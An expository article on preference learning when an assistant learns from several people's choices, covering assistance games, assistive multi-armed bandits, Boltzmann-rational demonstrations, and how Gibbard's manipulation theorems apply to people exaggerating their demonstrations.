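# When several people teach one assistant by their choices: bandit models of strategic behaviour

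## How an assistant learns from one person's choices, and what a second person changes

Preference learning tries to work out what people want from what they choose. Recommendation systems use clicks, and developers of language models use people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Most of the theory deals with one person and one machine, a setting in which the person has every reason to show what they want. That reason is weaker when one machine learns from several people and then acts for all of them, because a person can sometimes move the outcome closer to what they want by choosing as if they wanted something else.

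Suppose Ana and Ben share an office with a thermostat that runs from 18 to 24 degrees. On some days only one of them is in, and that person sets the temperature while an assistant (a machine that learns from their choices) records the setting. Later the assistant controls the thermostat for both. Ana likes 20 degrees best and Ben likes 22. A day is worth 10 points to each of them, minus the square of the number of degrees between the setting and their favourite. A day at 21 is then worth 9 points to either of them, and a day at the other's favourite is worth 6. Each setting is called an *arm*, a term from slot machines, and each choice the assistant records is called a *demonstration*.

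A *multi-armed bandit* is a repeated choice among arms whose average payoffs the player does not know at the start. Someone new to a town with four lunch places faces one, since each visit teaches them about only one place. *Regret* is the total reward from pulling the best arm every time, minus the total the player can expect to collect. Five lunches at a place 2 points worse than the best one add 10 to the regret. For a group, reward is measured by *social welfare*, the sum of everyone's rewards. In the office, 21 degrees yields 18 points a day and either person's favourite yields 16, so an assistant that holds the room at 20 for five days also has a regret of 10. A *dominant strategy* does at least as well for a person as any other, whatever the other people do. If Ana and Ben had separate rooms and the assistant kept each room at the temperature its occupant had chosen, choosing one's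 real favourite would be a dominant strategy.

### One person with the same goal as the assistant

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model of the one-person case that researchers now call an *assistance game*. A human and a machine act in the same environment, and both receive the human's reward as their payoff. The human knows the reward function, while the machine starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it as the human acts. The shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, though the rules of the game require neither.

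Their example is a person who needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, in any mix. The machine, which has seen only those two items, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. When θ is 0.49, a person who ignored the machine would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a machine that sees two staples infers that staples matter more and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 at the first step but gains 4.1 at the second.

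The same arithmetic gives the range of θ for which the person should make one of each. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ). One of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51, whatever θ is. The two totals are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.45, so by symmetry the person should make one of each for every θ from 41/92 to 51/92, or about 0.55. Someone working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

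*Honest play* means choosing what one would choose if the assistant learned nothing from it. A *distorted choice* is one that a person makes to change what the assistant infers, not for the choice's own reward. The person with θ = 0.49 distorts, and both sides gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same using 500 randomly drawn reward functions and a simulated human who steered across a grid before the machine took over. The machine had lower regret when the demonstrations gave up some reward to convey information than when they headed for the highest reward. They concluded that designers should expect experienced users to break a common assumption in this kind of software, that people demonstrate as they would act unobserved.

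### When the person is still learning too

The human in that game knows their own reward function from the start, which is a strong assumption. Few people can say whether they like durian before they have eaten any. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, replaced this human with one who finds out by experience. Each round of their model has three steps:

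1. The human suggests an arm, going by the earlier pulls and the rewards they brought.
2. The assistant sees the suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The human sees which arm the assistant pulled and what reward it paid. The assistant does not see the reward.

So the assistant is trying to maximise a quantity it never observes, and all its evidence about that quantity comes through the suggestions.

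The easy case is a human who already knows the arms and merely makes slips. Say this human suggests arm *i* with a fixed probability f_i in every round, and suggests the best arm, with probability f*, more often than any other. The assistant can then just pull whichever arm the human has suggested most often so far. Chan and colleagues proved that the expected regret of this rule never exceeds

Σ (μ* − μ_i) / (√f* − √f_i)²

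where the sum runs over the inferior arms and μ* − μ_i is the difference in average reward between the best arm and arm *i*. The number of rounds does not appear. The reason is that the chance of an inferior arm still leading the count after *t* rounds is at most exp(−t(√f* − √f_i)²), and these chances shrink so fast that their sum over all rounds is finite. With two arms and a human who suggests the better one 90 percent of the time, the formula allows at most 2.5 wrong pulls on average, ever. If the human manages only 60 percent, it allows about 50.

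In an ordinary bandit, regret has no such ceiling. Whatever strategy the player uses, there are payoffs for which regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. A player who sees only noisy rewards must keep returning to arms that look bad, in case the early results were bad luck. The comparison is a little unfair because the assisted human did all the learning before the game began. The theorem shows that copying a knowledgeable person's usual choice is easy.

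An assistant that pulls the most frequently suggested arm can fail badly when the person is still learning. Someone who tries a poor durian may never suggest durian again, so the assistant never serves another. Chan and colleagues proved a version of this for two arms, one of known value and one unknown, and a human who always suggests whatever has looked best so far. With positive probability, the human and the assistant settle permanently on the same wrong arm, and regret keeps growing in proportion to time. The assistant can avoid this if the human at least suggests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other. It reserves some rounds for trying each arm regardless of the suggestions, and makes these rounds rarer over time without ever stopping them. The average regret per round then approaches zero.

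### Why a poor player can be easy to assist

Better learners don't always make better partners. A counterexample is *win-stay-lose-shift*, a strategy for arms that give a reward of either 1 or 0. The human suggests the last arm again if it gave 1 and otherwise suggests another at random. Alone, this strategy is weak because even the best arm sometimes gives 0, and the human then switches to another. A fixed fraction of all pulls therefore goes to inferior arms, however long the game lasts.

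An assistant removes this weakness. It cannot see the reward, but it has a record of the arm it pulled last, so it can infer the reward exactly from the human's next suggestion. The reward was 1 if the human suggests the same arm again and 0 if the human suggests any other. The assistant can therefore reconstruct the full history of rewards and run the best possible bandit strategy instead of following the suggestions.

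Chan and colleagues tested this in simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, setting each arm's chance of giving a reward at random and training a neural network to act as the assistant. Assisted win-stay-lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5. The best unassisted strategy had 3.2, and they attribute the remaining difference to imperfect training of the network. They also ran simulations in which the assistant wrongly treated a human who was still learning as one who already knew the best arm and chose others only by mistake. The table shows how much assistance changed the total reward over the 50 rounds.

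| How the simulated human chooses | Assistant has the right model of the human | Assistant assumes the human already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Best average so far, with occasional random tries | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Each arm as often as it seems likely to be the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Arms that might still prove good, with some noise (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
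| Near-optimal play (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The strategy whose suggestions reveal the rewards exactly gained the most, but the gain became a loss when the assistant interpreted those suggestions using the wrong code. Another theorem in the paper sets a minimum on the information an assistant needs. Picking one arm out of four takes two bits. For the assistant to be wrong at most one time in ten, the human's suggestions must carry at least 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits about which arm is best. In the simulations, the pair's regret tended to be lower when the first five suggestions carried more information (a correlation of −0.82).

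A suggestion in this model carries no penalty, since the assistant can overrule it. Chan and colleagues also tried versions in which the human's choice takes effect whenever the assistant observes it. Win-stay-lose-shift was much less appealing in those versions, because every uninformed switch was an actual pull whose reward counted.

### How much the one-person model can bear

Chan has since become doubtful about the work. In his retrospective, *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, he writes that "no one in AI safety has really built upon the work" and that assistance games in general found little use because they were too hard to apply to large models. By 2022 the usual method was to train a reward model on human preferences and optimise a network against it, with no human acting alongside the machine and no allowance for people's uncertainty about their own wishes.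 He is also ambivalent about narrowing a broader project to bandits, which made theorems easier to prove but removed most of what made the original idea interesting. The first complaint seems slightly too harsh, since the 2020 work on several people starts from his finite-regret result. The complaint about simplicity is harder to answer, because the arms never change, nothing the players do alters their surroundings, and the "humans" are five short algorithms.

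Later work has loosened some of these limits, though still with only one human. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help build structures in Minecraft, with around 10^400 possible goals that only the human could see. The assistant completed about 27 percent of the goal structure itself, but its partner was a model trained to imitate people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solved the game exactly for problems where one step can settle the assistant's uncertainty.

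The most general guarantees come from Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In their game the human's preference may change from round to round. The human sees it and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both then see the common reward, which Chan's assistant does not see. Part of the difficulty is the number of possible policies. With five possible preferences and four actions on each side, there are 4⁵ × 4⁴ = 262,144 pairs. The paper measures *assistance regret*, the shortfall against the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, and gives algorithms for both players that run in reasonable time and approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of that pair's reward. Over T rounds the shortfall against this 63 percent grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as T^(1/2) if the two players agree on a code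 beforehand, so the shortfall per round approaches zero in both cases. The human's algorithm seldom changes policy, and the assistant's adapts quickly when it does. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. These guarantees require the human to follow the prescribed algorithm, which is a lot to ask of a person. The results also show that a common goal does not make coordination easy, since each action has to both earn reward and carry information.

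### The second person

In every model so far, a person who misled the assistant would suffer for it. If Ana worked alone, an assistant with a false idea of her favourite temperature would make her uncomfortable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already suggested future research on a machine that maximises the collective reward of people with competing objectives. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) took this up in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* and observed that the game is then "no longer fully cooperative", because the assistant maximises the sum of rewards while each person cares about only one term of it. In a second paper that year, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) described how people are tempted to mislead the assistant by exaggerating their likes and dislikes.

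In the office example, suppose the assistant assumes that each person demonstrates their favourite temperature, and sets the thermostat midway between the two. If both people are honest, this is the right rule, because the midpoint maximises the sum of their rewards. Ana demonstrates 20, Ben demonstrates 22, and the assistant holds the room at 21. Now suppose Ben sets the thermostat to 24 on the days when he is alone. The assistant infers that 24 is his favourite and holds the room at 22. Ben's reward rises from 9 to 10 points a day, Ana's falls from 9 to 6, and social welfare falls from 18 to 16.

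Ben has no dominant strategy under this rule, because his best demonstration depends on Ana's. It is 24 if she demonstrates 20, but 22 if she demonstrates 22. Ana is likely to change her demonstration in response. If she lowers it to 18, the midpoint returns to 21, the same temperature they would have reached by demonstrating honestly, but both have spent their days alone at a temperature they dislike.

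When Ben chooses 24 degrees, he gives up some reward now to move the assistant's estimate, as the person making paperclips did. That person moved the estimate towards the truth because the assistant's later action rewarded the person and the assistant equally, whereas Ben moves it away from the truth because Ana bears part of the loss. The assistant cannot fix this by discounting extreme demonstrations, because Ben's record is identical to that of someone who really likes 24 degrees, and that person would then lose out for being honest.

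However, Ben loses 4 points for each day he spends alone at 24, and gains 1 for each later day at 22 instead of 21. Distorting his choices therefore benefits him only if the assistant will run the thermostat for more than four days for every day he spends demonstrating. If he had only suggested temperatures, as the human does in Chan's main model, he would have lost no points.

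## The bandit game with several people, and what is lost even when all are honest

In the office thermostat example, the assistant only needed to know Ana's and Ben's favourite temperatures, because comfort falls off in the same known way on either side of a person's favourite. Most choices don't have this structure. If Ana likes noodles best for lunch, the assistant still doesn't know whether she would rather have a sandwich or a steak. The bandit model with several people leaves out such structure, and without it an assistant can fail the group permanently even if nobody distorts a choice.

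### The rules of the game

The earlier of the two 2020 papers on several people calls its model the *multi-principal bandit apprentice*. There are N people and M arms. Whenever anyone pulls arm *a*, each person *h* gets a reward R_h(a) between 0 and 1. People know their own rewards, which never change. In each round, the assistant either pulls an arm itself or picks one person to pull. It sees which arm that person pulls, but not anyone's reward from it.

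The welfare of an arm is the average of the rewards it brings:

w_a = (1/N) Σ_h R_h(a)

If w* is the welfare of the best arm and a_t is the arm pulled in round *t*, the regret after T rounds is

E Σ_t (w* − w_{a_t})

and the assistant tries to keep this small. Dividing by N has no effect on which arm is best, and totals are often easier to read.

The people already know the rewards, which are fixed, so nobody pulls an arm to learn what it is like. A pull only brings in reward and gives the assistant information. If the assistant could see the rewards, it could solve the problem by trying each arm once and adding up the rewards. Because the assistant picks who pulls, it always knows whose choice it is watching.

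Every round the assistant gives to Ana goes to what she likes, which may not be best for the group, but if it gives her too few rounds, it may misjudge what she likes. An *explore-then-commit* assistant handles this by watching for a fixed number of pulls, then pulling one arm from then on.

### Putting everyone's rewards on one scale

Adding up rewards across people requires a common unit, which can't be inferred from people's favourite arms. If all of Ben's rewards doubled, he would still pull the same arm. The model's common unit comes from assuming that each person's rewards sum to 1 over all the arms. Suppose Ana rates three lunch places 6, 4 and 0 on her own scale, and Ben rates them 0, 40 and 60 on his. Dividing each rating by that person's total gives (0.6, 0.4, 0) for Ana and (0, 0.4, 0.6) for Ben.

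Economists have long disputed whether such sums mean anything. As *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts, Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", and four years later John Harsanyi argued for comparing and adding utilities. Theorists who study the welfare that voting rules achieve often just adopt the sum-to-one assumption. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) and *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) both do so "following the literature", and the 2023 paper notes that the assumption is equivalent to letting people use any scale and then normalising.

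*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) collects reasons for normalizing utilities. One is that nobody can gain influence by multiplying all their numbers by ten. Another, which the paper calls somewhat "self-serving", is that there is little hope of proving a decent welfare guarantee if the numbers have no limit.

The assumption has drawbacks, though. If Ben really does get ten times as much out of lunch as Ana, scaling removes that difference. The scaled values also depend on which arms are on the list. Suppose Ana's favourite place opens an identical second branch. Her points are now 6, 6, 4 and 0, which scale to (0.375, 0.375, 0.25, 0), while Ben's numbers only gain a zero for the new branch. Before the branch opened, each person's favourite was worth 0.6 to the pair. Now Ana's is worth 0.375 and Ben's is still worth 0.6, although neither person's preferences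 have changed.

### An arm that nobody demonstrates

These scaled rewards are an example that Fickinger and colleagues give in the later of the 2020 papers.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Arm 2 is the best arm for the pair. It would also be the best if only the worse-off person's reward counted, since either of the other arms leaves one person with nothing. But if Ana and Ben play honestly and make no mistakes, Ana always pulls arm 1 and Ben always pulls arm 3, so the assistant never sees anyone pull arm 2. If it commits to one of the arms it has seen, the pair gets 0.6 every round instead of 0.8, losing a quarter of the possible welfare. The regret formula averages over people, so the regret is 0.1 a round, or 100 after a thousand rounds.

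The example explains two theorems about people who never make mistakes. With one such person, an explore-then-commit assistant has zero regret, whatever the rewards are, because the person's first pull is already the best arm and the assistant can repeat it forever. With several such people, regret grows in proportion to T for some rewards. Adding a second person removes the fixed upper bound on regret that Chan and colleagues proved for one person who knows the arms, and watching for longer doesn't restore it, because Ana pulls the same arm every time.

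An assistant that suspects arm 2 is a good compromise cannot confirm this from what it observes, because it would have seen exactly the same pulls if Ana's rewards had been (0.6, 0, 0.4) and Ben's (0.4, 0, 0.6). Arms 1 and 3 would then be worth 1.0 each to the pair, and arm 2 nothing. Always choosing arm 2 is optimal in the original case but would earn nothing in this one. Randomising helps only a little. If the assistant picks arm 2 with probability 1/6 and one of the favourites otherwise, the pair's expected loss is 1/6 of a point per round in both cases. Any other probability gives a larger loss in at least one of them.

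Replacing explore-then-commit with a better strategy would not remove the linear regret, because people who always pull their favourites give every strategy the same evidence. To learn more, the assistant would have to change what people pull, for instance by withholding the reward when someone repeats a choice.

### How much worse it can get

The loss can be much larger than a quarter. Suppose Ana's rewards are (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and Ben's are (0, 0, 1). Their favourites are again arms 1 and 3, but Ana hardly minds where lunch comes from and Ben minds a great deal. An assistant that settles on arm 1 collects a total of 0.34 a round, while arm 3 would give 1.33. The *welfare ratio* of a rule is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare the rule achieves, in the worst case. For two people with three arms and different favourites, it is about 4 if the assistant picks one of the favourites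 without knowing who cares more. Voting theorists call this ratio "distortion", a term unrelated to distorted choices.

For larger groups, a natural rule is to commit to the arm that is the favourite of the most people. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) sketches a short proof that the welfare ratio of this rule is at most M². With N people and M arms, the winning arm must be the favourite of at least N/M people. Each of them gets at least 1/M from it, because each person's rewards across the arms sum to 1 and no other arm gives them more. The winner's total is therefore at least N/M². No arm can be worth more than N, so the ratio is at most M², or 100 with ten arms.

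Cases of roughly this size exist. Suppose there are 90 people and ten arms, and nine of the arms are each the favourite of ten people. The assistant breaks the tie in favour of an arm whose ten supporters barely care, with rewards of about 0.1 from everything, so this arm is worth about 1 in total. The other eighty people get slightly more than 0.5 from their own favourite and slightly less than 0.5 from the tenth arm, which nobody ranks first. The tenth arm is worth about 41, but the assistant misses this compromise, as it did with Ana and Ben. When there are fewer people than arms, the worst case grows in proportion to N × M instead of M², according to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025). A group whose members share a favourite loses nothing, and these bounds don't show how common the bad groups are.

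### What mistakes reveal

So far, everyone has chosen without error. In the general version of the model, a person pulls arm *a* with probability proportional to exp(k·R_h(a)), where *k* measures how precisely they choose. At k = 0 they pull at random, and as *k* grows they come closer to always pulling their favourite. Researchers call this *Boltzmann-rational* choice.

Take k = 5. The weights on Ana's three arms are e³, e² and e⁰, or about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so she pulls them about 71, 26 and 4 percent of the time. When she slips, she lands on arm 2 about seven times as often as on arm 3, and this reveals something that her favourite alone could not. The rewards follow from the frequencies p_a by the formula

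R(a) − R(b) = (1/k) ln(p_a / p_b)

For arms 1 and 2 the logarithm is 1, so their rewards differ by 0.2. For arms 2 and 3 it is 2, so their rewards differ by 0.4. The only rewards that have these differences and sum to 1 are (0.6, 0.4, 0). After doing the same for Ben, the assistant can add the two sets of rewards and commit to arm 2.

While the assistant is watching, Ana's slips lower her reward from 0.6 to about 0.53 per pull, but they raise the total for her and Ben from 0.6 to about 0.65, because she usually picks the compromise when she makes a mistake.

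Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved an extreme case of this for one person. The person chooses between an option worth θ, a positive whole number, and an option worth nothing. If they are perfectly rational, they always take the first, and an observer learns nothing about the size of θ. If they are Boltzmann-rational, they take it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−kθ)). This probability differs for every θ, so anyone who knows it exactly can work out θ.

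The word "exactly" is important here because large rewards are hard to tell apart from choices. At k = 1, a person passes up a reward of 5 about once in 149 choices and a reward of 10 about once in 22,000, so an observer would need to see a very large number of choices to tell a 10 from an 11. But the effect also appeared with limited data. Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions and let the observer see up to 30 steps at a time. With 30 steps, every kind of irrationality they tried except one had some setting that made the rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

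### How many pulls it takes

The main limit on the estimate is how rarely Ana pulls arm 3. In 20 pulls at *k* = 5, there is about a one-half chance that she never pulls it, and the formula then contains a zero. The table shows how the difficulty depends on *k*. Its last column gives roughly how many pulls each person must make to bring the standard error of arm 2's lead over arm 1 down to 0.1, when the true lead is 0.2.

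| k | How often Ana pulls arms 1, 2 and 3 | Pulls needed from each person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42%, 35%, 23% | 1,250 |
| 5 | 71%, 26%, 4% | 150 |
| 10 | 88%, 12%, 0.2% | 480 |
| 20 | 98%, 2%, 0.0006% | 41,000 |
| No mistakes | 100%, 0%, 0% | No number is enough |

Preferences are hard to learn when people choose almost at random, because noise hides them, and also when people hardly ever slip, because the slips that carry the information are very rare. For this pair, k = 5 is close to the easiest level to learn from, and even then 150 lunches each takes over half a year of working days.

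### What the assistant must know about the noise

The frequencies determine only the product of *k* and the differences in reward. Someone with rewards of about (0.47, 0.37, 0.17) and *k* = 10 pulls the three arms in the same proportions as Ana does with *k* = 5, and both sets of rewards sum to 1. The assistant therefore has to get *k* from another source.

If the assistant is wrong about *k* by the same factor for everyone, it still picks the best arm, because all the estimated differences in reward shrink or grow together. It can pick the wrong arm when the factor differs between people. Suppose Ana chooses carefully, with *k* = 15, and Ben is always in a hurry, with *k* = 5, but the assistant assumes 15 for both. It gets Ana's rewards right and estimates Ben's as about (0.22, 0.36, 0.42). The estimated totals are then 0.82 for arm 1 and 0.76 for arm 2, so the assistant commits to arm 1,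 Ana's favourite, and the pair again loses a quarter of the possible reward. With these rewards, this happens whenever one person's *k* is more than twice the other's and the assistant assumes they are equal.

The assistant has in effect mistaken Ben's haste for indifference. This kind of mistake also gives people a reason to look more decided than they are. According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), people's utilities are comparable if and only if a common unit can express them all. An assistant that assumes the same *k* for everybody uses consistency of choice as that unit. It therefore gives more weight to people who choose more consistently, and it's hard to see why they should count for more.

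The shape of the noise matters as well as its level. Suppose Ana and Ben pulled each arm with a probability equal to its reward. With 100 pulls each, they would together pull the three arms 60, 80 and 60 times, in exact proportion to welfare, and the assistant could rank the arms just by counting pulls. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, credit this observation to earlier work on voting. But with exponential noise at k = 5, the counts would be about 74, 52 and 74, and an assistant that ranked the arms this way would put the best one last.

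Real people may also be biased in ways that neither formula captures. In the simulations by Chan, Critch and Dragan, treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could be worse than making no inference. Assuming the right kind of bias was often good enough, even if the assumed strength was wrong. All of this evidence comes from simulated people, because nobody knows real people's true rewards, so inferences about them can't be checked.

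Finally, the assistant needs to know who made each choice. Gölz and colleagues studied a large population in which each person makes a single noisy comparison between two options, and the answers are anonymous. Suppose a fifth of the population values option A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At k = 5, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other option. The assistant therefore cannot identify A as the best option from any amount of such data, although A's average value is 0.2 and every other option's is 0.08. Gölz and colleagues proved that with one comparison per person and many options, no rule can guarantee a welfare ratio better than about 2.5 at this noise level.

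How a rule uses noisy data also makes a large difference. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) models a large population in which each member submits one noisy ranking. At k = 5, two standard rules that use all the pairwise comparisons in the rankings have a welfare ratio of at most about 5.1, however many options there are. A rule that counts only first choices can do far worse, with a ratio of about 49 when there are a hundred options. The bandit assistant has an advantage over all these rules because it picks who pulls and can ask the same person again, which lets it keep Ana's record separate from Ben's.

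## Why a person can gain by distorting their choices

If Ana and Ben pulled each arm in proportion to the reward it gives them, the assistant could find the best arm just by counting pulls. But someone who knows the assistant counts pulls has a reason to pull differently.

### The exaggeration dilemma

In the lunch example, the three arms give Ana rewards of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and Ben rewards of (0, 0.4, 0.6). Each of them pulls 20 times while the assistant watches. The assistant takes the share of a person's pulls that go to an arm as that person's reward from it. If both pull in proportion to their true rewards, Ana pulls the three arms 12, 8 and 0 times and Ben pulls them 0, 8 and 12 times. The totals are 12, 16 and 12, so the assistant commits to arm 2, and each of them gets 0.4 a round from then on.

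Now suppose Ana pulls arm 1 all 20 times. The assistant infers that her rewards are (1, 0, 0) and commits to arm 1, which gives Ana 0.6 a round and Ben nothing. Moving three pulls from arm 2 to arm 1 would also be enough. With 15 pulls of arm 1 and 5 of arm 2 from Ana, the combined counts are 15, 13 and 12. If Ana always pulls arm 1 and Ben also exaggerates by always pulling arm 3, the two arms tie at 20 pulls each. The assistant then tosses a coin, and each person can expect 0.3 a round.

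| | Ben spreads his pulls | Ben always pulls arm 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana spreads her pulls | 0.4 each | Ana 0, Ben 0.6 |
| Ana always pulls arm 1 | Ana 0.6, Ben 0 | 0.3 each |

Ana gets more by always pulling arm 1, whatever Ben does, and the same goes for Ben and arm 3. But if both do this, they get 0.3 each, when they could have had 0.4. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

In the thermostat example, Ben had to spend uncomfortable days alone at 24 degrees to distort his choices, but Ana gives up nothing by distorting hers. While the assistant watches, she earns 12 points from 20 pulls of her favourite arm, compared with 12 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.4 = 10.4 from a faithful spread. Her play even meets the definition of honest play, since she would always pull arm 1 if the assistant learned nothing from it. The person who spreads their pulls gives up reward to inform the assistant, and the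 other person can exploit this.

All this assumes that people spread their choices voluntarily. If Ana pulls arm 2 only by mistake, she can't simply decide to stop. But she can take more care, which works as exaggeration if the assistant assumes that everyone chooses equally precisely.

With two people, always pulling one's favourite arm is a dominant strategy under this rule, whatever the rewards are. The favourite wins unless the other person always pulls a different arm. In that case the two arms tie, and no other strategy would have done better. With a third person, Ana no longer has a dominant strategy, because her best choice depends on what the other two do. Suppose Ben always pulls arm 2 and Cleo, a new colleague, always pulls arm 3. If Ana pulls arm 1, her favourite, all 20 times, the three arms tie, which is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she gives just one of those pulls to arm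 2, it wins with 21 pulls and she gets 0.4. But if Ben and Cleo have together pulled arm 1 ten times, arm 2 29 times and arm 3 once, Ana must pull arm 1 every time. It then wins by 30 to 29, and moving one pull to arm 2 would reverse the result.

### Gibbard's theorem, from ballots to demonstrations

Counting pulls is a crude rule, and one might hope that a cleverer one would give Ana no reason to think about the others. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that voting rules can't achieve this in general. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, restates the result. Take any rule that picks one option from people's rankings without using chance. At least one of these things is true of it:

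- In some situation, someone can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.
- One person is a *dictator*, who always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes.
- At most two outcomes are possible.

The theorem guarantees that a situation of the first kind exists, but gives no idea of how often it comes up.

Fickinger and colleagues pointed out that Gibbard's results still apply when people pull arms, steer a robot or set a thermostat instead of submitting rankings. The results also cover *game forms*, which are procedures where each person picks a strategy from a finite list and the combination of strategies determines the outcome. With three arms and 20 pulls, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible demonstrations. If people can watch each other and react, a strategy is a plan for every possible history, so the list is far longer, but it is still finite provided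 that the watching ends at some point.

The result carries over from votes to actions. Suppose that an assistant used no chance and that everyone had a dominant demonstration, whatever their ranking of the arms. If each person gave a ranking to a stand-in, who then carried out the dominant demonstration for it, the arrangement would be a voting rule. Nobody could gain by giving a false ranking, because the stand-in would then replace the person's best demonstration with another one. By Gibbard's theorem, the voting rule would therefore have a dictator or at most two outcomes.

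The voting rule can produce every outcome that the original procedure can. Suppose some set of demonstrations leads to arm 2, and suppose everyone ranks arm 2 first. We can then replace each person's demonstrations with those of their stand-in, one person at a time. No replacement can leave that person worse off, and they already have their favourite, so the outcome stays at arm 2. Once all the demonstrations have been replaced, arm 2 is the voting rule's outcome for these rankings.

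Economists call the stand-in argument the *revelation principle*, and *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation* cites Gibbard's 1973 paper and a 1981 paper by Roger Myerson for the classic version. The argument holds however the assistant interprets what it sees, so the theorem would still apply to an assistant with a more accurate model of human choice or a much larger neural network.

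### When the assistant can toss a coin

Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the result to procedures that use chance. He called a procedure *straightforward* if everyone has a dominant strategy, whatever their preferences. This is a weaker condition than being *strategyproof*, which requires honesty to be a dominant strategy. He proved that when people use their dominant strategies, any straightforward procedure amounts to a random choice among procedures that are either *unilateral*, meaning only one person can influence the outcome, or *duple*, meaning only two outcomes are possible.

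The assistant that counts pulls is an example when it serves only two people. Each person's dominant strategy is always to pull their favourite. If Ana and Ben both do this, the assistant ends up tossing a coin between their favourites, as if it had picked one of them at random and obeyed that person. Its designers meant it to find compromises, but these strategies turn it into a random dictatorship.

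A similar limit applies if the assistant needs a ranking of all the arms, say because its first choice may be unavailable. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) studies rules that combine people's rankings into one group ranking. Two basic properties of such a rule are that it treats everyone equally and that it ranks one option above another whenever everybody does. No strategyproof rule has both properties if there are at least five options and an even number of people, or four options and a number of people divisible by four. The base cases of the proof were settled by computer.

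### What the theorems assume

The theorems apply only when there are at least three possible outcomes. With two arms, the assistant can let everyone pull once and go with the majority. If Ana distorts her choice, she has to pull the arm she likes less, which can only help that arm win.

They also apply only if people's preferences can take any form. They don't cover the thermostat, because each person has a single favourite temperature and becomes less comfortable as the room gets warmer or cooler than that. Suppose Cleo likes 23 degrees, Ana still likes 20 and Ben 22, and the assistant sets the room to the middle of their three demonstrations. If everyone is honest, that is 22. Ana would like it cooler, but demonstrating 18 instead of 20 changes nothing. She can move the middle value only by demonstrating more than 22, which makes the room warmer. Honesty is a dominant strategy for all three.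 With whole-degree settings, 22 also gives them the highest total reward.

Fickinger and colleagues doubted that this exception helps much with demonstrations in general, because rewards in real tasks can have many separate peaks. Lunch places, for example, have no natural order along a line. Scaling everyone's rewards to sum to 1 doesn't help either, because every ranking of the arms remains possible.

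The last important condition is that the demonstrations themselves matter little to people compared with the assistant's later actions. Gibbard's voters care only about the outcome, but Ana also eats the lunches she demonstrates. In the earlier of the two 2020 papers, Fickinger and colleagues therefore applied the 1973 theorem only where this condition holds. When the demonstrations matter more, the loss from a bad choice can keep people honest.

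*Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) points out that the 1978 proof also relies on the list of strategies being finite. It adds that nobody had yet fully described the truthful rules in which people report numbers on a continuous scale. The restriction to finite lists hardly matters for demonstrations, since a thermostat has a limited number of settings and an assistant stores a limited number of digits.

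### The rules that survive

Gibbard's 1977 paper gives examples of strategyproof rules for rankings. One, called random dictatorship, draws a ballot at random and picks its top option. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen mention a unilateral rule that tosses a coin between the one influential person's top two options, so that person doesn't always get their favourite. The table shows the expected total reward for Ana and Ben under these rules if they are honest. It assumes that the coin-toss rule draws the influential person at random and that coin tosses settle ties.

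| Rule | Expected total for Ana and Ben |
|---|---|
| Best arm for the pair (not strategyproof) | 0.80 |
| Random person, then a coin toss between their top two | 0.70 |
| Two random arms, then a majority vote | 0.67 |
| Random person's favourite | 0.60 |

Under random dictatorship, the pair therefore loses a quarter of the possible reward. Each expects 0.3 a round, the same as when both exaggerate. Always obeying Ana would also yield a total of 0.6, but she would get all of it.

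Tossing a coin between the top two does better because arm 2 is second on both lists. But it would waste half the rounds if Ana and Ben both loved arm 1 and got nothing from the others. One might reasonably demand that a rule never pick an arm if there is another that everyone prefers. Gibbard proved that with three or more options, a strategyproof rule based on rankings can meet this demand only by choosing a dictator, either fixed or drawn at random.

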